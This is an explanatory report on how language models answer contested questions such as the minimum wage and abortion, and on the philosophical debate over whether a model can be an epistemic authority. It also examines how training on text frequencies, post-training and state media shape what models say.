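# Language models as authorities on contested questions, and the problem of measuring fairness between sources and viewpoints

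## Background: how a language model answers, and five kinds of contested question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and search engines now use them to write a summary above the usual list of links. People ask them contested questions, which are questions that informed people or large groups disagree on and that no agreed procedure has settled. Examples include whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment and whether abortion should be legal. A chatbot will usually reply to such questions within seconds, and each of several stages of training and software can affect its answer.

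### How an answer arises

Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text, mostly web pages but also books, academic papers and computer code. Companies rarely publish the exact mix for their commercial models, but some research groups do. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, a collection the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a whole word but sometimes part of one.

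The model then learns one task, predicting the next token. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, a model given the opening "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "participants", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. At a probability of 50%, it would have been about 0.7. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text. After trillions of tokens, the predictions closely match the patterns of the text, including how often people write one thing rather than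 another.

At this point the developers have a base model, which does not answer questions reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question about the capital of Italy. The model may well continue with more quiz questions, because one such question usually follows another in the training text. For the same reason, the side it takes on a disputed subject depends largely on the preceding text. Given the opening lines of a union leaflet on the minimum wage, it continues the leaflet, and it does the same with an employers' briefing.

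Further training, called post-training, turns this predictor into a model that replies. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which pair instructions with good responses. They then train it on pairs of its own answers, marked with the one that people preferred. Finally, they train it on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a test. No program can check whether abortion should be legal, so the form of the reply to such a question has to come from the demonstrations, the preferences and, at some companies, written principles on how a model should handle disputes.

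Post-training takes much less time than the training before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a fully open family of models, which learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text in the first stage alone. For the larger version, training the base model took about 47 days, while post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Yet post-training strongly influences whether a model answers a question about abortion with a verdict, a survey of opinions or a polite refusal.

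A model's weights contain nothing from after its cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, as Barolo notes. Many chatbots therefore add retrieval, fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use and cite. The system sends a query, receives a set of pages, and places passages from them in the prompt, next to the user's question and any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, and the model still predicts the next token, but the text it continues now includes those passages. If the search misses a relevant page, that page can affect the answer only through what the model learned from it in training.

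In the last stage, software picks each token using the probabilities the model supplies. Always taking the most likely token makes the prose repetitive, so most systems draw at random, under a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model, asked for a yes or no on whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At a temperature of 1, about six users in ten will read "yes". At 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.2 it becomes 88 to 12. If the software always takes the most likely token, everyone reads "yes". The model is the same in every case, but someone comparing many users' answers would see a divided source at a temperature of 1 and a unanimous one when the software always takes the most likely token.

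Early draws also matter more than late ones, because the model predicts each token from the text so far. An opening "yes" makes reasons for "yes" more likely in the sentences that follow. Some models, including one version of Olmo 3, produce a long intermediate text before they reply. The software draws that text token by token too, so chance can affect the response before the visible answer begins.

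Whatever the settings, the user normally sees only one sampled answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes an answer as a single path through a huge network of possible continuations. It contrasts this with older search engines, which ranked existing documents and left the reader to compare them. A chatbot may list its sources, but it gives the user one text, with the material already selected and combined.

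### How many people ask

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents to an international survey in 2026 had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Simon co-authored the survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many people also come across model-written answers without seeking them out, and 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI answer or summary in a search engine that week.

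American figures are similar. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 42% said they use chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*), and six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About half of adults never use a chatbot, so for a fair number of people, search summaries may be the main contact with a model's answers.

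News is a smaller use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call a chatbot their main news source. But a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, which makes the model a judge of other sources as well as a source itself.

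In Simon's figures, 75% of people who had used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. Convenience seems to attract them more than trust does, since 64% gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. These figures are self-reported, and they count people rather than questions. They also do not separate settled questions, such as the capital of Italy, from contested ones, such as the minimum wage, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people ask a model about a real dispute.

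### Standing and fairness

When a language model answers a contested question, two further questions arise that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model has the standing to settle the dispute. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is so much better placed on a subject that its word gives special reason to believe what it says. A patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis treats the doctor as an epistemic authority. Whether a language model can be one is disputed. The second question is whether the model is fair, or whether it favours one party, or one party's sources, over another. This is complicated because neutrality between viewpoints has several rival definitions.

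Giving each side a fair hearing is different from reaching the correct answer. A debate moderator makes sure each speaker gets a proper hearing and should not announce who is right. An arbitrator does rule, and may rule correctly after giving one side a poor hearing. A chatbot reply that sets out the case for and against a higher minimum wage is like the moderator's work, while a reply that the increase will cost jobs is like the arbitrator's. Many replies do both, with a few balanced paragraphs and then a verdict.

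### Five kinds of contested question

The importance of either question depends on the kind of disagreement behind the request. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study that uses posts from an online debate forum, includes a common way to sort disputes. A proposition of fact makes a claim about the world that evidence or logic could in principle resolve. A proposition of value judges something good, bad, right, wrong or important. A proposition of policy says what people or governments should do.

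This sorting is too coarse for this report in some places. It groups factual questions that experts have resolved with those that still divide them. It has no separate category for disputes over what a word means, or for questions whose answer depends on the asker's situation. Policy claims also usually combine a claim about consequences with a judgement about which consequences matter. Allowing for these points gives five kinds of contested question.

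Some questions are settled among experts but disputed in public. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the climate, mainly through the burning of fossil fuels, but part of the public in many countries does not accept this. The question counts as contested because the public has no procedure for settling it that all sides would accept as final, even though the evidence is not evenly divided. It is also narrower than the political argument around it. When Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose issues for their study of political neutrality, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, they wanted questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" rather than "is climate change occurring?"

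Other factual questions remain open among experts, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Economists have studied this for decades, and some studies find job losses while others find little or no effect. The results depend on how large the rise is relative to local wages and on which places or workers the researchers use for comparison. A narrower version of the question may have a much firmer answer, since few economists would expect a very small rise in a high-wage city to have the same effect as a doubling in a poor region. Questions can also move between open and settled as evidence comes in, and a model without retrieval will miss any shift after its training cutoff.

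Another kind of contested question is a dispute of values, such as whether abortion should be legal. Stray and colleagues use this question, with "legal in all/most cases" as one side and "illegal in all/most cases" as the other. It would be a proposition of policy under the forum study's definitions, but the disagreement is mostly about values. Two people can accept the same medical facts about pregnancy and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus, or about how much weight a woman's control of her own body should have against it. More data, for example on how a ban affects women's health, would help with smaller points but wouldn't resolve the main disagreement.

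In a dispute over a concept, people agree on what is happening but disagree about which word fits. Suppose a country holds regular elections that the opposition could win, but its government has packed the courts and closed hostile newspapers. People who define democracy as a system of competitive elections will call this country a democracy, while people who also require independent courts and a free press will not. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives a related example from voting theory. It treats the question of which properties a voting rule should have as conceptual, but not the question of whether a given list of properties is self-contradictory, because mathematics can decide that. The paper also counts ethics as conceptual, and the border between disputes over concepts and disputes over values is blurred. A rough test is to imagine that both sides adopt the same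 definition. The argument about the country may then end or become an argument about facts. The argument about whether abortion should be legal would continue, because few of the people in it disagree about what "legal" means.

Finally, an answer may depend on context, as when someone asks whether they may record a phone call. New York law generally requires the consent of only one person on the call, who can be the one recording it. California requires everyone's consent for a confidential call. Two people can therefore give opposite answers and both be right. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) sorts issues by whether they are global or regional and by whether a recognised standard exists. It treats written local law as a case of regional consensus, which holds only within the law's territory. The asker needs to be told which rule applies or asked where the callers are. Even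 then, a lawyer might hesitate over which state's law governs a call between New York and California.

### Gun control as a mixed case

A question often belongs to several kinds at once. "Should the country ban assault weapons?", for example, involves all five. Public health researchers broadly agree that a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide there, which many gun owners doubt. Researchers have not settled whether past bans on assault weapons reduced deaths from mass shootings. How to weigh a right to own weapons for self-defence against the safety of other people is a matter of values. "Assault weapon" is a disputed concept, and laws that use the term define it by different features, such as a folding stock or a pistol grip. Finally, whether a rifle the asker owns is lawful depends on where they live.

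Stray and colleagues list gun control among their values-based issues, which is reasonable when the question is whether to support a policy. That category fits less well when a user asks only whether a ban would save lives. Researchers can study that effect, and the user could get a fair summary of the values on both sides without learning anything about it.

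## Can a system without beliefs be an epistemic authority?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a ban on assault weapons would save lives, and believes the reply without checking further. The user has treated the model as an epistemic authority, much as a patient treats a good doctor. The doctor has beliefs about the patient's illness, but on most accounts a language model has no beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a system without beliefs can be an epistemic authority.

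### Authority and expertise

According to the fullest definition in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a source A is an epistemic authority for a person S if and only if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's goals in some domain, and that A has this ability because A is in a substantially better position in that domain than S. The definition also specifies a time and the epistemic good that S seeks, such as knowledge or understanding.

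The domain clause is there because human authorities are rarely authorities on everything; a virologist, for example, has no special standing on plumbing. Chatbots write about viruses, plumbing and gun law in the same assured prose, so a reader can easily carry trust over from a domain where it is warranted to one where it is not. The time clause allows authority to lapse. Jäger borrows an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor who has always given sane advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority.

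The word "substantially" excludes near-equals. Jäger says we would not normally call A an authority for S if A is right 80% of the time and S 78% of the time. The requirement that an authority be able and prepared to help excludes a brilliant researcher who can't or won't explain anything to a beginner. This requirement is awkward to apply to a model, which is not willing or unwilling in the ordinary sense, though its developers did build it to respond to questions.

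"Truly believes" combines two conditions that other definitions separate, S's belief that A is in a superior position and the truth of that belief. If the belief were enough, a charlatan would be an authority for everyone he fooled. Jäger calls A a de facto authority if A's position is actually superior, even if nobody has noticed, but his fullest definition also requires S to recognize that superiority.

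Authority depends on who is asking, but expertise does not. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2018 definition, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. In an example Jäger borrows from Michel Croce, a grandmother who knows a little about how fish breathe can be an authority on the subject for her grandchild without being an expert. So an argument that models are not experts doesn't settle whether a model could be an authority on the minimum wage for a user who has never read a study of it.

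### Beliefs or a reliable position

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two accounts of what an authority must have. Belief-based views, for which he cites Goldman, require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Functional views, for which he cites Rico Hauswald, require only that it be in a superior position to provide reliable knowledge. A system with no beliefs would get a mixed result on Goldman's test for experts, because it would have no false beliefs but also no true ones.

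*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out the belief-based argument against language models as epistemic authorities, as Hauswald discusses it. The argument is that an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a domain than novices do, and that knowing and understanding require mental states such as belief. Language models have no such states, so they cannot be authorities. Hauswald sees three ways to respond: accept the conclusion, grant that models do have the mental states, or change the account of authority.

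*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy (Bell, 2026), notes that models could have mental states under functionalist theories of mind, which hold that a state counts as a belief if it plays the right role in a system's workings. It adds that some philosophers are optimistic even about present systems. Bell nonetheless presumes that current systems have no mental states. A defence of model authority that relied on models having mental states would have to wait for an answer to one of the most disputed questions in philosophy.

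*Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (Hauswald, 2025) instead changes the account of authority. In its definition, as Mizrahi quotes it, a user defers to a model by taking its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs can be such signs if they are reliably related to the truth, even if the model doesn't believe them.

Lange gives several reasons to think some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities. They fill advisory roles that human experts used to fill, they make fewer errors than those experts in some narrow tasks, and the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. He adds that both kinds of source are opaque, since a patient can rarely follow a specialist's reasoning either. But opacity is no reason to believe a source. The argument depends mainly on the lower error rates, and Lange's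 examples of them come mostly from specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans. He is more guarded about language models, and cites a 2023 finding that their answers to multiple-choice questions could vary with the order of the options.

It also seems obvious to Lange that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, so he counts this against any theory that says they can't, including theories that require an authority to have beliefs. A defender of that requirement can easily reply that people treat these systems as authorities but may be mistaken, as they are with a charlatan, who is recognized as an authority without actually being epistemically superior.

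AI researchers are divided in the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes language models by what they do, which is to pursue epistemic goals and shape what people know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues focus on what the models lack, and use the term "Epistemia" for the situation in which systems give fluent and convincing answers without the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs.

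### Thermometers and tree rings

People trust things that have no beliefs. A parent who reads 39°C on a thermometer is justified in believing that the child has a fever. The sensor responds to heat, so the reading would have been lower if the child had been cooler, and the manufacturer has checked the device against known temperatures. Jäger accepts that we speak of instruments, theories and traditions as having authority, but he considers the authority of persons more fundamental, because people made those things while finding out about the world. He may well be right, but the parent still has good reason to believe the reading.

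Bell thinks Hauswald's definition is too broad. The rings of a tree reliably indicate its age, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority on it, and authority would amount to mere reliability. A defender could accept that tree rings are an authority. A better answer is to restore Jäger's requirement that the source be able and prepared to help. Tree rings can't answer questions, whereas a chatbot answers questions across a whole subject and fits its replies to the person asking. This solves the problem, but it makes authority depend partly on how conveniently a source presents information, which doesn't make its answers any more likely to be true.

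A chatbot is harder to trust than a thermometer because it produces sentences on every subject instead of measuring one quantity over a marked range. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources do not carry over to chatbots. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, conclude that AI is a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. If so, the comparison with thermometers is useful only for showing that a lack of beliefs does not by itself disqualify a source.

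### Accuracy without understanding

A different objection grants that a system may be highly accurate and denies that this makes it an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and intellectual character of the person who has it. Their argument comes down to this:

1. Expertise in a domain requires a certain relation to understanding, and the exercise of intellectual abilities.
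2. AI systems do not stand in that relation and do not display those abilities.
3. So AI systems are not epistemic experts, however accurate their predictions.

The claim about what expertise requires matches how people ordinarily use the word "expert". Nobody would call a student a medical expert for memorising the answers to last year's examination, even if the student got a perfect score on it.

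The claim about AI systems is easier to dispute. Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of the systematic connections within a complex whole, which usually involves weighing the reasons for and against a thesis. Teachers test for this by changing the problem. They might ask a student who is learning about the minimum wage what would happen if one employer dominated the town, or whether a study from a rich city applies to a poor region. If a model answered such questions as well as a good student, that would also be evidence that it understands. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that performance is only a sign of understanding, and that it is a reliable sign in students because we already know what kind of mind they have. That reply has some force, but it makes the argument depend on what a model is rather than on any mistakes it makes.

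The most effective response disputes neither premise. A 2026 paper by Boisseau attacks the analogy between AI and experts. Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. The grandmother example shows that a source can have authority without expertise. Ferrario and colleagues seem to accept some of this, since they hold that AI can have a weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice.

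They also propose a different candidate for expertise, the hybrid agent formed when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking. This hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. An economist who uses a model to search hundreds of wage studies, and who can spot a bad comparison group, might form such a hybrid with it. A user who copies a question into a chatbot and accepts the answer probably doesn't, although that user most needs an authority.

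### The argument from bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term for speech made without regard for the truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, lists the conditions usually drawn from his essay. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true or what the audience ends up believing, and they try to hide that they are bullshitting. They are not lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to oppose it. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

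Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the idea to language models. They use a broad definition, on which bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. "Hard" bullshit includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" bullshit does not, so even a system with no intentions can produce the soft kind. Mizrahi builds an argument about authority on this claim:

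1. Language models are bullshit machines.
2. The output of a bullshit machine deserves no epistemic respect, because it cannot serve as a reliable sign of the truth.
3. So language models are not epistemic authorities.

Fisher agrees in spirit with Hicks and colleagues, who call models bullshit machines because they are indifferent to the truth, but finds a gap in their argument. If indifference is an attitude, a system without a mind can't have it. Hicks and colleagues answer that indifference is just the lack of an attitude, so a mindless system is automatically indifferent. Fisher replies that the system would still have to be a speaker to bullshit. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't a speaker telling anyone to be quiet.

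Fisher therefore suggests a substitute, "mindless bullshitting", which means answering a factual question with a factual claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. The charge now concerns a procedure that someone could inspect. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It produced a detailed story, set in the summer of 1992, that included photographers. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of any such incident. Two replies a month apart are weak evidence, since randomness in how the model picks words could explain the difference. But her general point holds. If a model's drafts are checked against outside sources before the user sees them, the model is not bullshitting in this sense. Such a check is less useful on a contested question, because the outside sources disagree,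 and finding a claim in one of them shows mainly that somebody made it.

The premise about respect is weaker still. In a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt himself says that bullshit need not be false. A thermometer has no attitude to the truth either, yet its readings are excellent evidence of the temperature. Hicks and colleagues could point out that, unlike a chatbot, a thermometer makes no utterances and doesn't seem to be trying to inform anyone. That is a fair complaint about appearances, but it doesn't affect how often the chatbot is right. Hauswald made reliability the issue in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, his reply to Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Wyatt, in *Output first*, also wants to drop Frankfurt's approach and judge models by the quality of their outputs.

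Indifference to the truth matters so much in a politician because concern for the truth is most of what connects a person's words to the facts. An instrument needs some other connection. A thermometer has a physical one, while a language model's would have to come from its training and from whatever documents or checks the system adds. The bullshit argument is a good reason to ask how strong that connection is, but it can't show that there is none.

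### Who answers for the answer

Mizrahi also argues that even highly reliable language models do not deserve the respect due to an authority, because they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them to account. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reaches the related conclusion that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes the same difficulty in research. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and a widely held view is that this requires trust, which is possible only towards someone who can answer for what they did. This view is hard to reconcile with relying on opaque AI systems, which cannot answer for what they do.

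One reply is that a user can rely on a model without trusting it in this richer sense, as people rely on a railway timetable. Timetables have publishers who vouch for them, and an AI company could in principle vouch for its model's answers in the same way. At present, chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which falls far short of that. Accountability also gives people some evidence of reliability. Patients know that a surgeon who could lose her licence has a strong motive to be careful. Users of a model have less of that assurance, so they need more evidence from other sources, most obviously the model's track record.

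Responsibility also matters to whether model output is testimony, a claim that a hearer accepts on someone's word. Bell reports that most accounts require the testifier to have a communicative intention. Jäger explains that some philosophers go further and treat telling as an offer of assurance ("take my word for it"), which makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim if anyone challenges it. On either account, a model without intentions does not testify, although its replies read as if it did.

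Many philosophers respond by adjusting the concepts, an approach that Bell calls the Revisionary Stance. Examples include Hauswald's new definition of authority and Ori Freiman's "AI-testimony", which covers an output that states or implies a proposition, reaches its audience with no human directly involved, and comes across to them much as human testimony does. Bell tests Freiman's definition on the case of a student who has several models write an essay about the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. This seems to be a clear case of learning from a model, yet it may fall outside the definition because the student chose the essay. Bell's larger complaint is that new definitions don't resolve practical questions, such as which of two chatbots to believe when both count as authorities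 and they disagree.

Bell prefers to keep the old concepts and model the AI as a human testifier, using a theory of analogy from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The analogy requires that the human and the system share observable features, that these features produce the property of interest in the human, and that no known difference between the two stops the features from producing it in the system. A layperson can choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Chatbots also have track records and biases, so the same method should work for them.

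This is sensible for choosing between two chatbots, and it needs no theory of machine minds. It helps less with the question of authority itself. Bell says that whether it is correct to defer to an expert does not seem to depend on the expert having intentions. Sparrow et al. think that someone has to take responsibility for a machine's output before it can justify a belief, so for them the lack of a speaker is exactly the kind of difference that undermines the analogy between experts and models. Anyone who uses the analogy to defend deference to a model has to answer this objection first.

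### Showing superiority on a contested question

These objections do less damage to the functional view than the thermometer example does to the belief-based view. But the functional view makes a model's authority depend entirely on whether it is better placed than the user, and the user needs some reason to think it is. A model could be a de facto authority on the minimum wage without anyone being able to tell. A user who believed on a hunch that it was better placed would be right, and would meet Jäger's definition as worded, but only by luck. Lange's own account of deference solves this problem by requiring users to withhold deference when a question lies outside the system's "validated domain".

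When the correct answers are known, a model's advantage over its users should be easy to demonstrate if it is large enough to confer authority. Suppose a tester gives the model and a group of users separate random sets of questions, and wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model's true rate of correct answers is 80% and the users' is 60%, each side needs about 80 questions. If the rates are 80% and 78%, as in Jäger's example, each side needs about 6,500.

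When experts agree on a question that the public disputes, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, their conclusions can serve as the answer key, though people who reject the experts will also reject the test. A tester can usually look up in the statute which consent rule applies to a recorded phone call. No answer key exists for whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A tester could instead use related questions, for instance by asking the model to predict the results of wage studies published after its training cutoff. A good score would be real evidence, but it would apply to the disputed question only if that question resembled the ones in the test, and questions often stay open because they are unlike those that researchers have managed to answer.

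The two sides of the abortion debate do not agree on what a correct answer would be, so there is no rate of correct answers to compare. The same is true of a dispute over the meaning of "democracy". A model might still qualify as an authority by improving people's understanding. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but helps other people understand the question better by giving them new reasons and showing them how their old ones fit together. This ability would also need to be demonstrated, and a tester could check whether people who had used the model explained the opposing case more accurately than people who had not. A model that passed would have some standing as a guide to the arguments about abortion, but the result would not make it an authority on whether abortion should be legal.

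## Does learning from text prevent a model from settling contested questions?

A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. A language model's answer depends first of all on what people have written, and some critics infer that a model can report what people say in a dispute but cannot determine who is right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for matching the probability of text, whether or not the text is true.
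2. On a contested question, how often people write a claim is poor evidence of its truth.
3. Nothing that happens after this training repairs the problem.
4. So a model cannot determine the answer to a contested question.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that true and false sentences have the same status inside a model because both are drawn from one probability distribution. They say that a larger model only estimates the probabilities better, and that retrieval makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Vidotto similarly says that models give misleading answers in disputed domains partly because they are optimized for plausibility instead of truth.

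### What prediction rewards

Suppose 70% of the texts that take a side on the minimum wage support claim A, that raising it reduces employment, and 30% support claim B, that it does not. A model that gives A a probability of q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, falls to 0.611 at 0.7, and rises to 0.765 at 0.9. The minimum is at 0.7, where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero. The loss depends on the share of texts supporting each claim, not on how the minimum wage affects employment. Even if B is true, a model that gives B a probability of 99% has a loss of 3.23, more than five times the minimum, and training will push it back towards 70% for A.

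But the 70% is an average over many kinds of text. The split might be even in economics journals and 90 to 10 in the newsletters of an employers' association, so what a user reads depends on which kind of text the chatbot's reply most resembles.

Factors other than frequency also affect what a model learns. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%. A natural explanation is that random errors have no pattern to learn, but Krestnikov's two attempts to confirm a mechanism of this kind failed. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type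 of problem, the preference disappeared, and the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%. It fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

The losing side in a long dispute rarely makes random errors. Economists who expect job losses and those who expect little effect each have a consistent theory and a set of favoured studies. If one camp is wrong, its writings probably resemble the consistent false rule more than the random errors. But the result may not hold generally, because Krestnikov's models were much smaller than commercial ones and did shift away from one false rule of a different design and towards the truth.

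The experiment also shows how a frequency-matching model can appear to favor the truth. If half the solutions are correct and the errors are split evenly among ten forms, the model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution wins every one-to-one comparison. A similar effect can distort answers to a disputed question. If 40% of texts answer the minimum-wage question with a flat "yes" and 60% give one of a dozen qualified answers, software that always picks the most likely option may well reply "yes".

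A model trained to predict text can sometimes learn to tell what is true from what merely sounds true, because facts help to predict text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave partly trained versions of Olmo 3 a list of obvious claims marked true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then tested surprising claims, for instance that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Some versions judged these claims by truth, while others from nearby points in the same training run judged them by how plausible they sounded. Performance also swung sharply on an arithmetic test with a misleading pattern in the examples, where the larger Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

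The first premise is therefore right about what training rewards, but a trained model may still contain more than a tally of claims.

### When a majority is good evidence

How strongly a 70% majority of texts supports an answer depends on how the texts were produced. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to voters choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If the voters judge independently, and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With 101 independent sources, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.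 A model that matched the frequencies of answers in such a library would be very well informed.

If 101 websites copy one source, the majority is right only as often as that source, which is 60% of the time. Real cases usually fall between complete copying and complete independence. If the 101 websites repeat five independent studies about equally often, the majority is right about 68% of the time, as it would be with five independent voters. If a single study accounts for more than half of the copies, the figure drops back to 60%. Independence can also make the majority less reliable. On a question that most people get wrong, where each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent sources is right about 2% of the time.

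Governments can supply copies on a large scale. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media, meaning outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. Such articles make up a substantial share of all web text in some languages, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) that models write more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Commercial models also answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese than when given the same prompts in English.

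The comparison across countries is only a correlation, and a developer's own policy could explain some of the Chinese results. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found a similar gap, with state-aligned framing in 16% of replies to Chinese prompts and 6% of replies to English ones. The gap was nearly constant across model families, which fits an explanation based on the text available in each language better than one based on a single company's choices.

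A model that follows the majority on each claim can end up with inconsistent beliefs, even if its sources are independent and competent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* treats a model as forming its beliefs by combining the judgements in its training texts. The "discursive dilemma" can arise with three economists. One thinks that large rises in the minimum wage cost jobs and that the proposed rise is large, so she expects job losses. Another agrees that large rises cost jobs but thinks this one is small. The third thinks it is large but denies that large rises cost jobs. Two of the three accept each premise, but two of the three reject the conclusion that the rise will cost jobs, so a model that sided with the majority on every claim would contradict itself.

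So the second premise is true of many contested questions, but not of all questions. Agreement among most texts is good evidence when competent people reached their views independently, but a model trained only on the texts may have no record of whether they did.

### What post-training, retrieval and reasoning change

Training a model on human ratings may not help it settle contested questions. A rater who does not know whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment can only reward the reply that seems right, so the model learns the raters' opinions as well as those of the people who wrote its training text.

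Newer models are nonetheless better at rejecting plain falsehoods. In a study published in November 2025, a Stanford team put 13,000 questions to 24 models, using 500 true statements and 500 that the team had made false by changing a detail. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from GPT-4o onwards correctly judged 91.1% of the true statements and 91.5% of the false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models. But the team took its facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, so the true version of a statement was probably also the more common one. A high score therefore doesn't show that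 a model judges statements by their truth rather than by how often they appear.

The models had more trouble reporting what a person believes. If a user writes "I believe that", adds a falsehood, and asks whether they believe it, the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o gave that answer 64.4% of the time, against 98.2% for true beliefs, and DeepSeek R1 only 14.4% of the time (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*). In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), senior researcher James Zou gives the example of someone who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains. ChatGPT, when asked what fraction this person believes humans use, explains that the idea is a myth.

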